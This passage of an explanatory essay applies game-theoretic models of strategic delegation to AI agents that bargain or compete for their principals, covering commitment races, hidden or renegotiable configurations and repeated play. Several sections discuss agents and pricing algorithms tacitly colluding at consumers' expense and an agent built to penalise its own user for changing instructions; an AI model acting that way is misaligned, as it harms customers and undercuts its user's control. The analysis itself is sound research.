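If principals can choose a $40 minimum, a $60 minimum, or none, the $40 minimum earns more than faithfulness against all three opponents. It earns $70 instead of $50 against a faithful agent, $50 instead of $30 against another $40 minimum, and $40 instead of $20 against a $60 minimum. Once faithful agents are gone, principals face a game of chicken between the $40 and $60 minimums. A $40 minimum does worse than no minimum only against an opponent that demands more than $60 but less than $100.

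When both sides can choose any minimum, any pair of demands that exactly uses up the sum can be an equilibrium (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025, *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*). If the sum is $100 and the other agent insists on $70, the best response is to demand $30. If it insists on $30, the best response is to demand $70. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, narrows down the outcomes by asking which bargainers would survive in a population where they can recognise each other's strategies. When everyone knows the size of the sum, stubborn bargainers who insist on at least half survive, and they split the money equally.

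Who makes the final offer also matters. In Chlaß and Miettinen's game, a proposer offers a responder a share of €12. If they fail to agree, the proposer gets €2 and the responder gets nothing. A responder who cannot commit should accept almost any offer. If the responder can bind herself in advance to a minimum of €10, a self-interested proposer will pay it and keep €2. The proposer gains nothing from committing to a minimum, because she sees the responder's demand before making her offer and can already claim everything that remains. Her own minimum could only prevent a deal.

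### When nobody knows how much there is to divide

The $40 minimum was harmless because everyone knew there was $100 to share. Suppose instead that the sum is equally likely to be $130 or $70, so it is still $100 on average. Principals set minimums before they know the sum, and the agents learn it when they negotiate.

| Average payoffs | Tough agents demand at least $40 | Tough agents demand at least $60 |
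|---|---|---|
| Both agents are faithful | $50, $50 | $50, $50 |
| The first is tough, the second faithful | $70, $30 | $80, $20 |
| Both agents are tough | $32.50, $32.50 | $32.50, $32.50 |

Two agents with $40 minimums now fail to agree whenever the sum is $70. Two agents with $60 minimums used to fail every time but now reach a deal when the sum is $130. Both versions are now prisoner's dilemmas, like the quantity example. A principal choosing between the two minimums would do best with $60 against every type of opponent.

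Ellingsen finds that when there is enough uncertainty, bargainers who adapt to their opponents survive alongside stubborn, greedy ones, and some negotiations break down.

In many negotiations, each side is also unsure what a deal is worth to the other. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) studies a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. The two sides submit sealed prices and trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

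Even faithful agents exaggerate in this setting. A seller who values the item at $3,000 asks for $4,500, because the chance of a better price is worth the risk of losing the sale. In equilibrium, trade happens only if the buyer values the item at least $2,500 more than the seller does.

A tough agent goes further. It acts as if its principal's valuation were less favorable to a deal than it really is, and the other side knows the size of this distortion. The equilibrium distortion is $1,000 for each side. These are the expected gains, with the tough side's first in the middle row:

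| | Expected gains |
|---|---|
| Both agents are faithful | $703, $703 |
| One is tough, the other faithful | $740, $513 |
| Both agents are tough | $540, $540 |

When both sides are tough, the chance of a trade falls from about 28% to 18%, and total gains fall by 23%. Heifetz and colleagues call this a prisoners' dilemma type of inefficiency.

Their model also gives a test for when a little toughness helps. For each dollar of exaggeration, the principal gains a dollar more on a completed deal than the agent perceives, but fewer deals go through. Against a faithful opponent, the benefit outweighs the loss from missed deals if the principal's average gain per completed deal is less than a third of the range of possible valuations. Here the average gain is $2,500 and a third of the range is about $3,333, so a little toughness helps.

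Rewarding agreement can encourage toughness, because a deal is then worth more. If a third party pays both sides for reaching a deal, the best payment is about $1,667 per side when agents are faithful. It is about $3,333 when principals can choose tough agents, and this payment raises each side's equilibrium distortion from $1,000 to $1,667.

Over time, people may copy whatever has worked for others. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, find that under a broad class of bargaining procedures, a population ends up moderately tough, provided opponents can see how tough each bargainer is. But Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, tough behavior can survive even when it destroys almost all the gains.

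### Why some distortion helps in almost every game

The examples so far differ in which distortion helps, but in each, some distortion beats faithfulness against a faithful rival. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that this holds very generally.

They consider a family of distortions that vary in degree, where zero is faithful and positive and negative degrees are opposite distortions. In one such family, a player with a positive degree cares about the rival's payoff, and one with a negative degree wants the rival to do badly. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every such family, some nonzero degree earns a player more than faithfulness does when the rival is faithful. They note that the same result applies to someone who hires a delegate.

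The price example shows why. Suppose firm 1's agent overstates its cost by *c* dollars and the rival is faithful. If the rival did not react, firm 1 would lose about 0.28*c*² dollars. The rival's reaction gains firm 1 about 2.67*c* dollars when *c* is small. At *c* = $1, the loss is about 28 cents and the gain about $2.70. At *c* = 10 cents, the loss is about 0.3 cents and the gain about 27 cents. A distortion one-tenth the size cuts the loss to a hundredth but the gain only to about a tenth, so a small enough distortion in the right direction is always worthwhile.

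The general proof uses the same comparison. Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the principal's true payoff when her agent plays *x* and the rival plays *y*, and let both moves depend on the degree of distortion *d*. A slight distortion changes her payoff at the rate

(∂*U*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*d*) + (∂*U*/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*d*).

The first term is the effect of her own agent's change in behavior. It is zero when *d* = 0, because a faithful agent chooses the *x* that maximises her payoff, and near a maximum, small changes make almost no difference. The second term is the effect of the rival's reaction. If it isn't zero, a small distortion helps her in one direction and hurts her in the other.

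The second term is zero if the rival's move does not affect the principal, or if the rival does not react. Heifetz and colleagues prove that such games are mathematical exceptions, because an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs or the distortion can make the term nonzero. But they may be common in daily life. When an agent buys printer paper from a shop with fixed prices, the shop does not react to the agent's goals, so a distorted objective can only make the purchase worse.

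The proof also requires that players can adjust their actions by arbitrarily small amounts and that the equilibrium does not lie at the edge of what they can do. Otherwise a small distortion may change nothing. Suppose the firms in the price example can only set prices in multiples of $5. The agent that treats cost as $7.50 then charges $45, but the rival's best response is still $40, so Firm 1 earns $1,575, which is $25 less than with a faithful agent. Heifetz and colleagues note that distortions can still help in some games with a limited set of moves, but such games need a separate analysis.

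Rivals must also be able to see each other's preferences, although noisy observation is enough in one of the paper's examples. Finally, there must be no other equilibria arbitrarily close to the one under study. Games that repeat indefinitely usually fail this condition, which matters for AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly. In such games, a slight change in one agent's goals could lead to many different patterns of play, some better for its principal and some worse.

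Where these conditions hold, the theorem supports the claim that universal faithfulness is unstable. It compares distorted and faithful agents only against a faithful rival, so it does not show that faithfulness is strictly dominated. It also does not show that tougher agents do better in general. In a game where a slightly spiteful agent helps, a slightly altruistic one hurts, but the reverse may be true in another game.

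The theorem also does not determine how much a principal can gain. In the quantity example, the best distorted agent earned $450, while a faithful one would have earned $400 against the same rival. In the price example, misstating cost can add at most about $7 to a profit of $1,600. If working out the right distortion and testing the agent cost $10, the principal in the price example would keep the faithful agent.

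## What happens when both sides send distorted agents?

When both owners in the quantity example distort their agents, each earns $288 instead of the $400 she would earn if both agents were faithful. Mutual distortion is still an equilibrium, because each owner controls only her own agent and earns more by distorting it, whatever agent her rival sends. The shared loss is therefore not enough to keep sensible principals faithful.

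Because of this loss, each owner would pay up to $112 a round for an agreement that kept both agents faithful. But each could earn more by breaking the agreement, so they need a reason to keep it, such as an enforceable contract or the prospect of future dealings.

### The best reply to a distorted agent

The reply that critics usually have in mind is counter-delegation, or answering in kind. Whether this is wise depends on the game.

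In the quantity example, the best reply to a distorted agent is a milder distortion. Suppose firm 1 sends an agent that understates cost by $15, which is the best choice against a faithful rival. Firm 2 earns $225 if its owner sends a faithful agent and $253 if she sends one that understates cost by $11.25. Her understatement cuts firm 1's profit from $450 to $295.

Firm 1's owner still distorts her agent when she expects this reply. Suppose she configures her agent first, knowing that firm 2's owner will see it and respond. If she stays faithful, firm 2's owner sends an agent that understates cost by $15, and firm 1 earns only $225. Her best choice is to understate cost by $20. Firm 2's owner then understates it by $10, and firm 1 earns $300 while firm 2 earns $200. Firm 1's owner distorts more than she would against a rival who always stayed faithful, because her distortion now also leads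 firm 2's owner to choose a less tough agent.

In chicken, the best reply to a tough opponent is to yield, as the van's seller does when he faces the buyer's $13,000 limit. He could threaten to send a tough agent anyway, but the threat, like the buyer's limit, must be credible. It also comes too late to help him if the buyer's limit is already fixed.

### Moving first and reconfiguring

In the quantity example, an owner who configures their agent first earns $300, while each owner earns $288 if they choose at the same time, so both would like to go first. But $300 is still less than the $400 each would earn if both agents were faithful.

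When firms compete on price, the owner who configures their agent second earns more. In the price example, if both owners choose the best overstatement of cost, the first earns about $1,666 and the second about $1,670.

Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, report a related result by Barcena-Ruiz and Paz Espinoza on how long managers' contracts should last. The best reply to a long-term contract is another long-term contract when firms compete on quantity, but a short-term one when they compete on price. A short contract lets the owner respond to her rival, which is more valuable when moving second is an advantage.

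AI agents are easy to reconfigure between rounds, so an early lead may not last. The table shows what happens in the quantity example if the owners take turns reconfiguring their agents, each choosing the best reply to the agent she currently faces.

| | Firm 1 understates cost by | Firm 2 understates cost by | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Firm 1 reconfigures | $15 | $0 | $450 | $225 |
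| Firm 2 reconfigures | $15 | $11.25 | $295 | $253 |
| Firm 1 reconfigures | $12.19 | $11.25 | $297 | $286 |

From there both distortions settle at $12 and both profits at $288. Firm 1's owner made an extra $50 for one round, then earned over $100 less in every later round than when both agents were faithful. Neither owner ever wants to return to a fully faithful agent.

In Chicken, by contrast, once one side has a tough agent and the other a faithful one, neither side wants to change, so whichever was tough first can keep the advantage indefinitely. If both sides reconfigure their agents at the same time, each responding to the agent it last faced, they can instead get stuck in a cycle where both switch to tough agents, get no deal, and then switch back to faithful ones.

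### Races to commit

If the first to commit wins, each side will want to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can get caught in such races, and that committing too soon can end in disaster. These agents do not care how their options came about, so if a rival has already committed to taking most of the gains, they accept what is left. This makes committing first attractive.

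Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which attempts to commit sometimes fail and either side may wait instead of trying. In the only equilibrium, both sides try to claim everything. Suppose, for example, that the sum is $100 and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, independently. If only one side's commitment holds, that side takes the whole sum. If both hold, there is no deal, and if neither holds, they split the money equally.

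| Average payoff to the first side | The other side tries to commit | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to commit | $18 | $90 |
| It waits | $10 | $50 |

Trying is better in both cases. A side that yields to a demand for everything gets nothing, so it loses nothing by risking a deadlock. When both try, they fail to reach a deal 64% of the time.

Laboratory participants did much better than this. Chlaß and Miettinen had students divide €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one version, both sides could bind themselves to a minimum share before the proposer made an offer. By the end, almost everyone committed to €5 or €6 and talks rarely failed. In the last round, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in a version where nobody could commit.

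Chlaß and Miettinen think the students cared about reciprocity and equal opportunities. A principal could leave both motives out of an AI agent's objective. The students also knew the size of the sum, so an equal split was easy to find. A buyer and seller who do not know each other's valuations have no such obvious price to agree on.

An agent may also try to avoid losing the race by refusing to learn what the other agent has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can make commitments before they bargain, and can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated bargaining policy but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime to influence her. If Alice closes her channel and shows Bob that she has done so, he can no longer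 influence her by committing early. But Bob might do the same, and both might then lock in incompatible demands. The model allows this outcome because DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium.

The rules of the negotiation affect how much a race is worth. Miettinen and Perea (2009) study two sides who take turns making offers and can each commit, at a small cost, before every round. The side that makes the first offer gets the smaller share. If a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now, the side that offers first gets about 47% and the other side about 53%. Without commitments, these shares would be reversed.

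With more than two parties, the voting rule matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers groups whose members can declare a minimum share before they vote on a proposal. It finds that there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains if everyone must agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. A majority can leave out a member who demands too much, so an extreme commitment is less useful.

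### Who gains and who loses

So far "loss" has meant a loss to the principals, but their customers may gain. Economists measure a customer's gain by consumer surplus, the most she would have paid for what she bought minus what she paid. In the quantity example, where the price falls by $1 for each unit sold, total consumer surplus is half the square of total output. The table adds up everyone's gains in the three main examples, with overstatements of $7.50 for the soft agents.

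| | Principals' joint gain | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition, both agents faithful | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Quantity competition, one agent distorted | $704 | $968 | $1,672 |
| Quantity competition, both agents distorted | $576 | $1,152 | $1,728 |
| Price competition, both agents faithful | $3,200 | $3,200 | $6,400 |
| Price competition, both agents soft | $3,375 | $2,812.50 | $6,187.50 |
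| Van sale, both agents faithful | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Van sale, one agent tough | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Van sale, both agents tough, no deal | $0 | – | $0 |

When firms compete on quantity, two distorted agents cost the firms $224 and gain their customers $352. An agreement to use only faithful agents would therefore help the firms' owners at their customers' expense. When firms compete on price, soft agents gain the firms $175 and cost their customers $387.50. In the van sale, there is no third party to benefit. One tough agent moves money between the buyer and the seller, but two can eliminate the whole gain from the sale.

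The effect on customers can be hard to guess from how aggressive an agent looks. *Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response* (2022) considers a firm whose algorithm can detect and respond to rivals' price changes, while the rivals' algorithms can't do the same. The rivals know that the firm will undercut them, and all the firms end up charging more than the competitive price. This can harm consumers and reduce total welfare. It isn't collusion, because no firm gives up profit now to earn more later.

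### Faithful agents can also fail to cooperate

Even if neither firm in the quantity example distorted its agent, the two would earn less than they could. Two faithful agents produce 20 units each and earn $800 between them, while 15 units each would earn $900, so the $100 loss does not come from agents failing to serve their owners.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut and colleagues, separates the problem of control, whether each agent acts as its own principal would want, from that of cooperation, whether the agents work well together. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to the car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although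 they would average 4 if one took the beach road. If a passenger prefers the sea view, there is a separate problem of control, because her car's goals aren't hers.

Sourbut and colleagues split both problems into alignment and capability, which gives four measures:

- An agent's alignment with its principal depends on how similar their preferences are. After rescaling both sets of payoffs so that units do not matter, it is 1 minus half the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0.
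- An agent's individual capability is the share of the available payoff that it secures, on a scale from its worst possible reply to its best.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the welfare of the group as a whole.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium, toward the best total they could reach.

Any of the four can be high while the others are low. Sourbut and colleagues show that faithful agents that play perfectly can still fail to reach a good outcome, even when their preferences are almost identical. They also prove an upper limit on how far the principals can fall short of their best joint result. The limit rises when agents are misaligned with their principals, make mistakes or fail to cooperate.

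This is an upper limit on the damage misalignment can do, so it does not imply that every misalignment does harm. In the price example, soft agents are less aligned with their owners than faithful agents are, but both owners earn more with soft agents.

Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 random games at each step, with about ten outcomes each. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. In these small games, where coordinating is easy, alignment mattered more than capability, and low collective alignment limited what the principals could achieve even when everything else went well. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes. In a second set of experiments, they tried to infer the four measures from samples of play and found alignment far easier to estimate than capability.

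The results show that guaranteeing faithful agents would still leave much of the problem unsolved. These games did not test whether a principal would deliberately pick a misaligned agent, because the misalignment was random, not chosen by principals in response to each other.

### Can repeated dealings keep agents faithful?

When two firms compete every quarter, each can base its future behavior on what the other does now. Suppose both owners in the quantity example agree to send faithful agents, and if either breaks the agreement, both permanently go back to understating cost by $12. The most profitable breach earns an owner $450 instead of $400 for one quarter, a gain of $50, but costs that owner $112 in every later quarter.

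Whether an owner gains by keeping her agent faithful depends on the discount factor, which is what a dollar next quarter is worth today, allowing for the chance that there will be no next quarter. Lambertini and Trombetta show that the agreement holds if the factor is at least 25/81, which is the $50 gain from a breach divided by the $162 drop in profit after it. An owner who values next quarter's dollar at 31 cents or more does better by keeping her agent faithful.

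That condition is easy to meet, but others matter too. The owners must not know which round will be the last. If they did, both would distort their agents in that round whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to keep the agreement in the round before it, and by the same reasoning it would fail in every earlier round.

The owners must also notice breaches quickly. A distortion earns money only if the rival's agent reacts to it, but that agent may react long before its owner does. If the owner takes ten rounds to reconfigure, a breach earns $50 in each of those rounds, and the required discount factor rises from 0.31 to about 0.89. AI agents may deal with each other many times a day, which keeps the discount factor between rounds close to 1, but a slow owner could then miss thousands of rounds.

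Patient owners have little reason to stop at faithfulness. The same threat can support many other agreements, and those with softer agents are more profitable:

| Both owners agree that their agents will | Profit per firm | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| understate cost by $6 | $352 | 0.16 |
| be faithful | $400 | 0.31 |
| overstate cost by $5 | $428 | 0.42 |
| overstate cost by $15 | $450 | 0.61 |

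The last row is the full collusion that Lambertini and Trombetta study, in which the two firms together earn as much as a monopoly would. Repeated dealings can make it stable for both owners to send faithful agents, but owners patient enough for that can usually do better by sending agents softer than faithful ones.

Faithful agents have a better chance if the agents themselves can collude. In another version of Lambertini and Trombetta's model, managers with a discount factor of at least 9/17 agree to restrict output if their owners give them equally strong incentives to sell. Each owner then does best with a faithful manager. In the quantity example, two such managers produce 15 units each and both firms earn $450. An owner who distorted her manager's goals would gain nothing, because she would end the collusion and earn at most $450 by competing. Collusion raises the price from $60 to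 $70 and reduces consumer surplus from $800 to $450.

Economists disagree on whether distorted agents collude more easily than faithful ones. Lambertini, in *Delegation and Cartel Stability*, finds that they do if both firms reward sales. With the figures used here, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls from 9/17 to 1/9, mainly because firms earn $288 instead of $400 once collusion breaks down. Lambertini and Trombetta find no difference. The earlier calculation measures the temptation to cheat by the firm's profit, and the later one by the manager's own objective. An AI agent that pursues a distorted objective would decide by that objective, so the later result seems the better guide. The kind of distortion also matters. *Strategic delegation and collusion* finds that collusion is always harder to sustain when managers' pay depends on relative performance than when it depends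 on profit and sales.

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) studies firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a while, can discover each other's algorithms and can then revise their own. Under certain conditions, these firms inevitably collude. The outcome was very different for the owners who took turns reconfiguring their agents and ended up at $288 each. They replied only to the rival's current agent and ignored how the rival would respond next.

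Antitrust law may prevent the most profitable agreements. Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, show that contracts that reward managers for a rival's profits can produce the same outcomes as collusion in a repeated game. They argue that antitrust authorities should pay attention to such contracts. An AI agent's written objective could have the same effect as one of these contracts.

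Dealing with each other repeatedly can also keep bargainers faithful. Suppose the van's buyer and seller trade every month, and both expect that anyone who sends a tough agent will have to yield to one in every later month. Sending a tough agent then gains $2,000 once and loses $2,000 in every later month, so both stay faithful if a dollar next month is worth at least 50 cents today. But most van buyers never deal with the same seller again. To be deterred, a buyer would then have to worry about her reputation with other sellers, who would need some way of knowing how she had configured her agent.

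## Does the advantage survive if the configuration is hidden or can be changed?

In the examples so far, the other side knows about a distortion and expects it to last. Either condition may not hold for AI agents, because outsiders usually see an agent's messages but not its instructions, and whoever wrote the instructions can often rewrite them in seconds.

### When the rival cannot see the configuration

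Suppose firm 1's owner in the quantity example secretly tells her agent to understate cost by $12. Because the instruction is secret, firm 2's agent still produces 20 units. Firm 1's agent produces 26, the margin falls to $14, and firm 1 earns $364 instead of $400.

Firm 2's agent might suspect a distortion and cut its output to 16 units anyway. But then firm 1's owner would earn $484 by sending a faithful agent and only $448 by sending a distorted one. The suspicion would therefore be wrong, and the only stable expectation is that both agents are faithful.

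Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that this reasoning holds widely. If outsiders cannot see the contracts between principals and agents, the game has the same equilibrium outcomes as if the principals played it themselves. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that outsiders cannot see most real contracts, so Katz's result creates severe difficulties for the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas.

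Katz expects the conditions for his result to fail in most real cases. Everyone must know that the principal can write a contract that solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, terms that the principal adopts only to motivate the agent or to share risk may also commit her, even though no rival can read them. Rules that exist for some other internal purpose could work in the same way. For example, to prevent fraud, a company might forbid its buyers to pay more than $13,000 for a vehicle without a committee vote. A seller who has never seen the rule can guess that it exists and that the company would not secretly drop it for one van.

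This exception is less likely to apply to an AI agent that simply follows its instructions. The agent earns no wage and bears no risk, so its principal does not need special terms to manage it. The exception would matter more if training had made a model stubborn and its users could not change that. A rival who knew which model it faced could then expect it to be stubborn without seeing its instructions.

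A configuration is often only partly secret. Suppose firm 2 always sends a faithful agent, which has a known chance of seeing firm 1's configuration before play. Both agents know whether it has seen it. If it sees an understatement of *d* dollars, firm 1 gains *d*(60 − 2*d*)/9, as before. If it doesn't, firm 1 loses *d*²/4, whatever firm 2's agent has guessed. Firm 1's owner picks the *d* that gives her the highest average profit.

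| Chance that the rival sees the configuration | Best understatement of cost | Average gain over a faithful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $15.00 | $50.00 |
| 90% | $13.33 | $40.00 |
| 50% | $7.06 | $11.76 |
| 10% | $1.35 | $0.45 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |

Some distortion is worthwhile if there is any chance the rival will see it, because a small enough distortion costs almost nothing. But the gain shrinks much faster than the chance. At a 50% chance, the owner gains less than a quarter of the full $50. At 10%, she gains 45 cents, which probably isn't worth the effort of choosing a distortion.

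### When the rival's information contains errors

A rival may also get a report on every configuration, but the report is occasionally wrong. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

A small game shows why. For an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) adapted it from Bagwell's example, with payoffs in German marks. A leader chooses to be tough or moderate, and a follower then gives way or holds firm. The leader's payoff is listed first.

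| | Follower gives way | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by giving way to a tough leader and holding firm against a moderate one. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does best by being tough, and earns 4.80. If the follower can't see it, the leader earns more by being moderate, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and holds firm, so the leader earns 3.20.

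Now suppose she receives a report of his choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that he is tough, she will dismiss a report that he is moderate as an error and give way. But if she gives way whatever the report, he does better to be moderate and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which he is always tough. If she is instead certain that he is moderate, she will dismiss a report that he is tough as an error and hold firm. He then has no reason to be tough, so there is an equilibrium in which he is always moderate. The same is true if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

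Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only equilibria in which nobody randomises. With a 1% error rate, there is another equilibrium in which the leader is tough 99% of the time. A report that he is moderate is equally likely to be true or false, because he is moderate 1% of the time and reports are wrong 1% of the time. After such a report, the follower is indifferent and gives way 49% of the time. After a report that he is tough, she always gives way. The leader earns 4.78 on average, almost as much as the 4.80 he would get if she saw his choice perfectly. With a 10% error rate, he is tough 90% of the time and earns 4.60.

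The leader keeps its advantage in one equilibrium and loses it in the other, so it matters which one players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select an equilibrium favours the first. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, instead modelled many ways players might learn or evolve. Almost all of these processes could end with no advantage for the leader, and often that was the only possible outcome.

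Huck and Müller tested this with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. They gave 120 economics students fixed roles as leaders or followers and had them play five rounds, each against a new opponent. In one group of 40, followers always saw the leader's actual choice. In the other two groups of 40, they had a 1% or 10% chance of being shown the wrong one. Each leader in those two groups stuck a note recording his choice inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number decided whether the experimenters wrote the right or wrong choice on the outside, which was all the follower saw before deciding. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

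| Error rate | Tough leaders in the first round | Tough leaders in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 rounds) | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% (5 rounds) | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% (5 rounds) | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% (10 rounds) | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

A visible error rate made leaders cautious at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but with practice most of them became tough. This made sense, because followers in the groups with errors held firm in only 16 of the 212 cases where they received a report of toughness. Followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned this. Leaders with perfect information did not become tougher over time, and Huck and Müller suspect this was because they grew bored.

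Bagwell's problem therefore arises when followers reason well enough to ignore the report they are given. AI agents might come to reason this way, or they might take reports at face value, as the students did. The errors in the experiment were also random and the leader could not influence the report, whereas a principal who describes her own agent can choose what to report.

Information may also be accurate but costly to obtain. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity and price competition, even a small cost of observing the leader makes his commitment worthless. If the follower were sure that the leader had been tough, she would not pay to check, and he could then safely be moderate. As with noise, commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation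 Is Endogenous*, finds that when the second mover in a contest can pay for more or less precise information, there is an equilibrium with randomised choices that fully preserves the value of moving first.

Distortions can also survive noise when nobody chooses them for a particular interaction. Heifetz and colleagues studied a population in which successful types spread and each player sees the opponent's degree of distortion plus a random error of limited size. The distortions do not die out. If the population starts with a wide enough but limited range of distortions, it settles on the same overestimate as it would with perfect observation. Every type is always present, so players are never certain whom they face and have reason to use what they see. Heifetz and colleagues also note that in several related models, faithfulness is stable if opponents' preferences are completely unobservable.

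### Hidden toughness in bargaining

Secrecy protects faithful agents less well when one side moves after the other. Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with a bargaining game in which a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who plays for herself would accept $1, so the proposer offers her $1.

Suppose the responder can pay a delegate to respond for her. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer ($1) or accepting a high one ($5), while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. The proposer can see that he faces a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has. If he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the contract is weak, he should offer $1, since he keeps $5 if the delegate accepts. Otherwise he should offer $5 and keep $1 for certain.

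Both expectations can be part of an equilibrium. If the proposer expects a weak contract, hiring a delegate would waste money, so the responder plays for herself. If he expects a tough one, she hires a delegate and gets $5, as long as the delegate costs her less than $4 in total. Koçkesen and Ok find the second outcome more plausible. The responder would have no reason to pay a delegate to accept $1, because she could do that herself for nothing. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough.

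The tough delegate gets a high offer and accepts it, as a faithful one would, so the responder gains nothing by secretly weakening the contract. In the quantity example, by contrast, a distorted agent overproduces in every round, so the owner would secretly replace it with a faithful one. In general, Koçkesen and Ok show that hidden delegation can make a threat believable if the delegate never has to carry it out. Hidden delegation makes no difference in games where both sides move at once and there is only one equilibrium. When firms choose quantities in turn, it can help the firm that moves second but not the leader.

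Koçkesen and Ok also describe a later extension in which both sides can hire delegates under hidden contracts. Some of the possible outcomes are then better for both sides than what they would get by playing the game themselves.

The inference from "she sent an agent" to "it must be tough" is much weaker for AI agents, because it assumes that hiring a delegate is costly and only makes sense if the delegate is tough. Most people who send an AI agent to buy a van are probably trying to save time, so the seller learns little from their choice to send one. He might learn more if the buyer had paid a high price for an agent sold as a hard bargainer.

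*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases in which hidden delegation helps people who could have played for themselves. Whether it helps depends on how likely others are to observe the delegation, whether the game can repeat, and whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions. An AI agent's configuration can contain both an incentive, such as a goal of getting the best price, and an instruction, such as a rule never to pay more than $13,000.

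### When the principal can change the configuration

Even a visible configuration is a weak commitment if the principal can later change it. In Koçkesen and Ok's game, suppose the proposer offers $1 to the responder's delegate, whose tough contract leads him to refuse. Refusal would leave the responder with nothing. She and the delegate would both do better if they rewrote the contract so that he accepts, and shared the dollar. A proposer who expects this will offer $1.

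Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation has no commitment power if the principal and delegate know the same things and can renegotiate at any time without cost. Visible contracts are then no better than hidden ones. The commitment can survive if renegotiation costs enough, which in this game means at least $1, the amount the responder would gain by giving in.

Private information can also protect a contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* studies a firm that signs a contract with a third party to deter a competitor from entering its market. Suppose sharing the market earns the firm $2 million more than fighting if its costs are low, and $6 million more if they are high. Only the firm knows its costs. The contract requires the firm to pay a bank $4 million if it shares the market instead of fighting a competitor that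 enters.

If the firm's costs are low, it will fight, because sharing the market would gain it $2 million but the contract would make it pay $4 million. It would like to pay the bank $1 million to cancel the contract. But a firm with high costs would make the same offer to avoid paying the $4 million, and the bank can't tell the two apart, so it can reasonably refuse. The contract therefore commits the firm to fight when its costs are low. If the competitor would lose 1 from a fight and gain 2 from a shared market, it stays out when it thinks the firm is more than two-thirds likely to have low costs.

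A contract that made the firm fight regardless of its costs would not last, because the bank would never expect to collect anything and so would accept any payment to release the firm. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that a high-cost firm always ends up sharing the market.

In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) consider two principals who publicly announce their agents' contracts but can secretly renegotiate them. Each agent knows something that its principal does not. The public announcement can still commit a principal in some games, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and how the rival's action directly affects the principal. The same two features determine whether an owner wants a tougher or a softer agent when nobody can renegotiate.

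In all these models, commitment survives because something hinders a new agreement between principal and delegate. An AI agent usually creates no such obstacle, since it does not ask for payment before accepting new instructions and need not suspect that its principal is trying to cheat it. Unless something else prevents the principal from changing the configuration, her situation is close to the case in which Koçkesen and Ok find no commitment.

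Technology could make a configuration harder to change. Attar, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, works on contracts that remain in force even though the parties are free to renegotiate. The proposed design involves a principal and the agent she hires, but no rival. If the agent receives an offer to renegotiate, he can trigger a punishment. The design needs no outside enforcer and could run on existing smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. An AI agent using this design would have to penalise its own user for changing her mind.

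### A person who can step in

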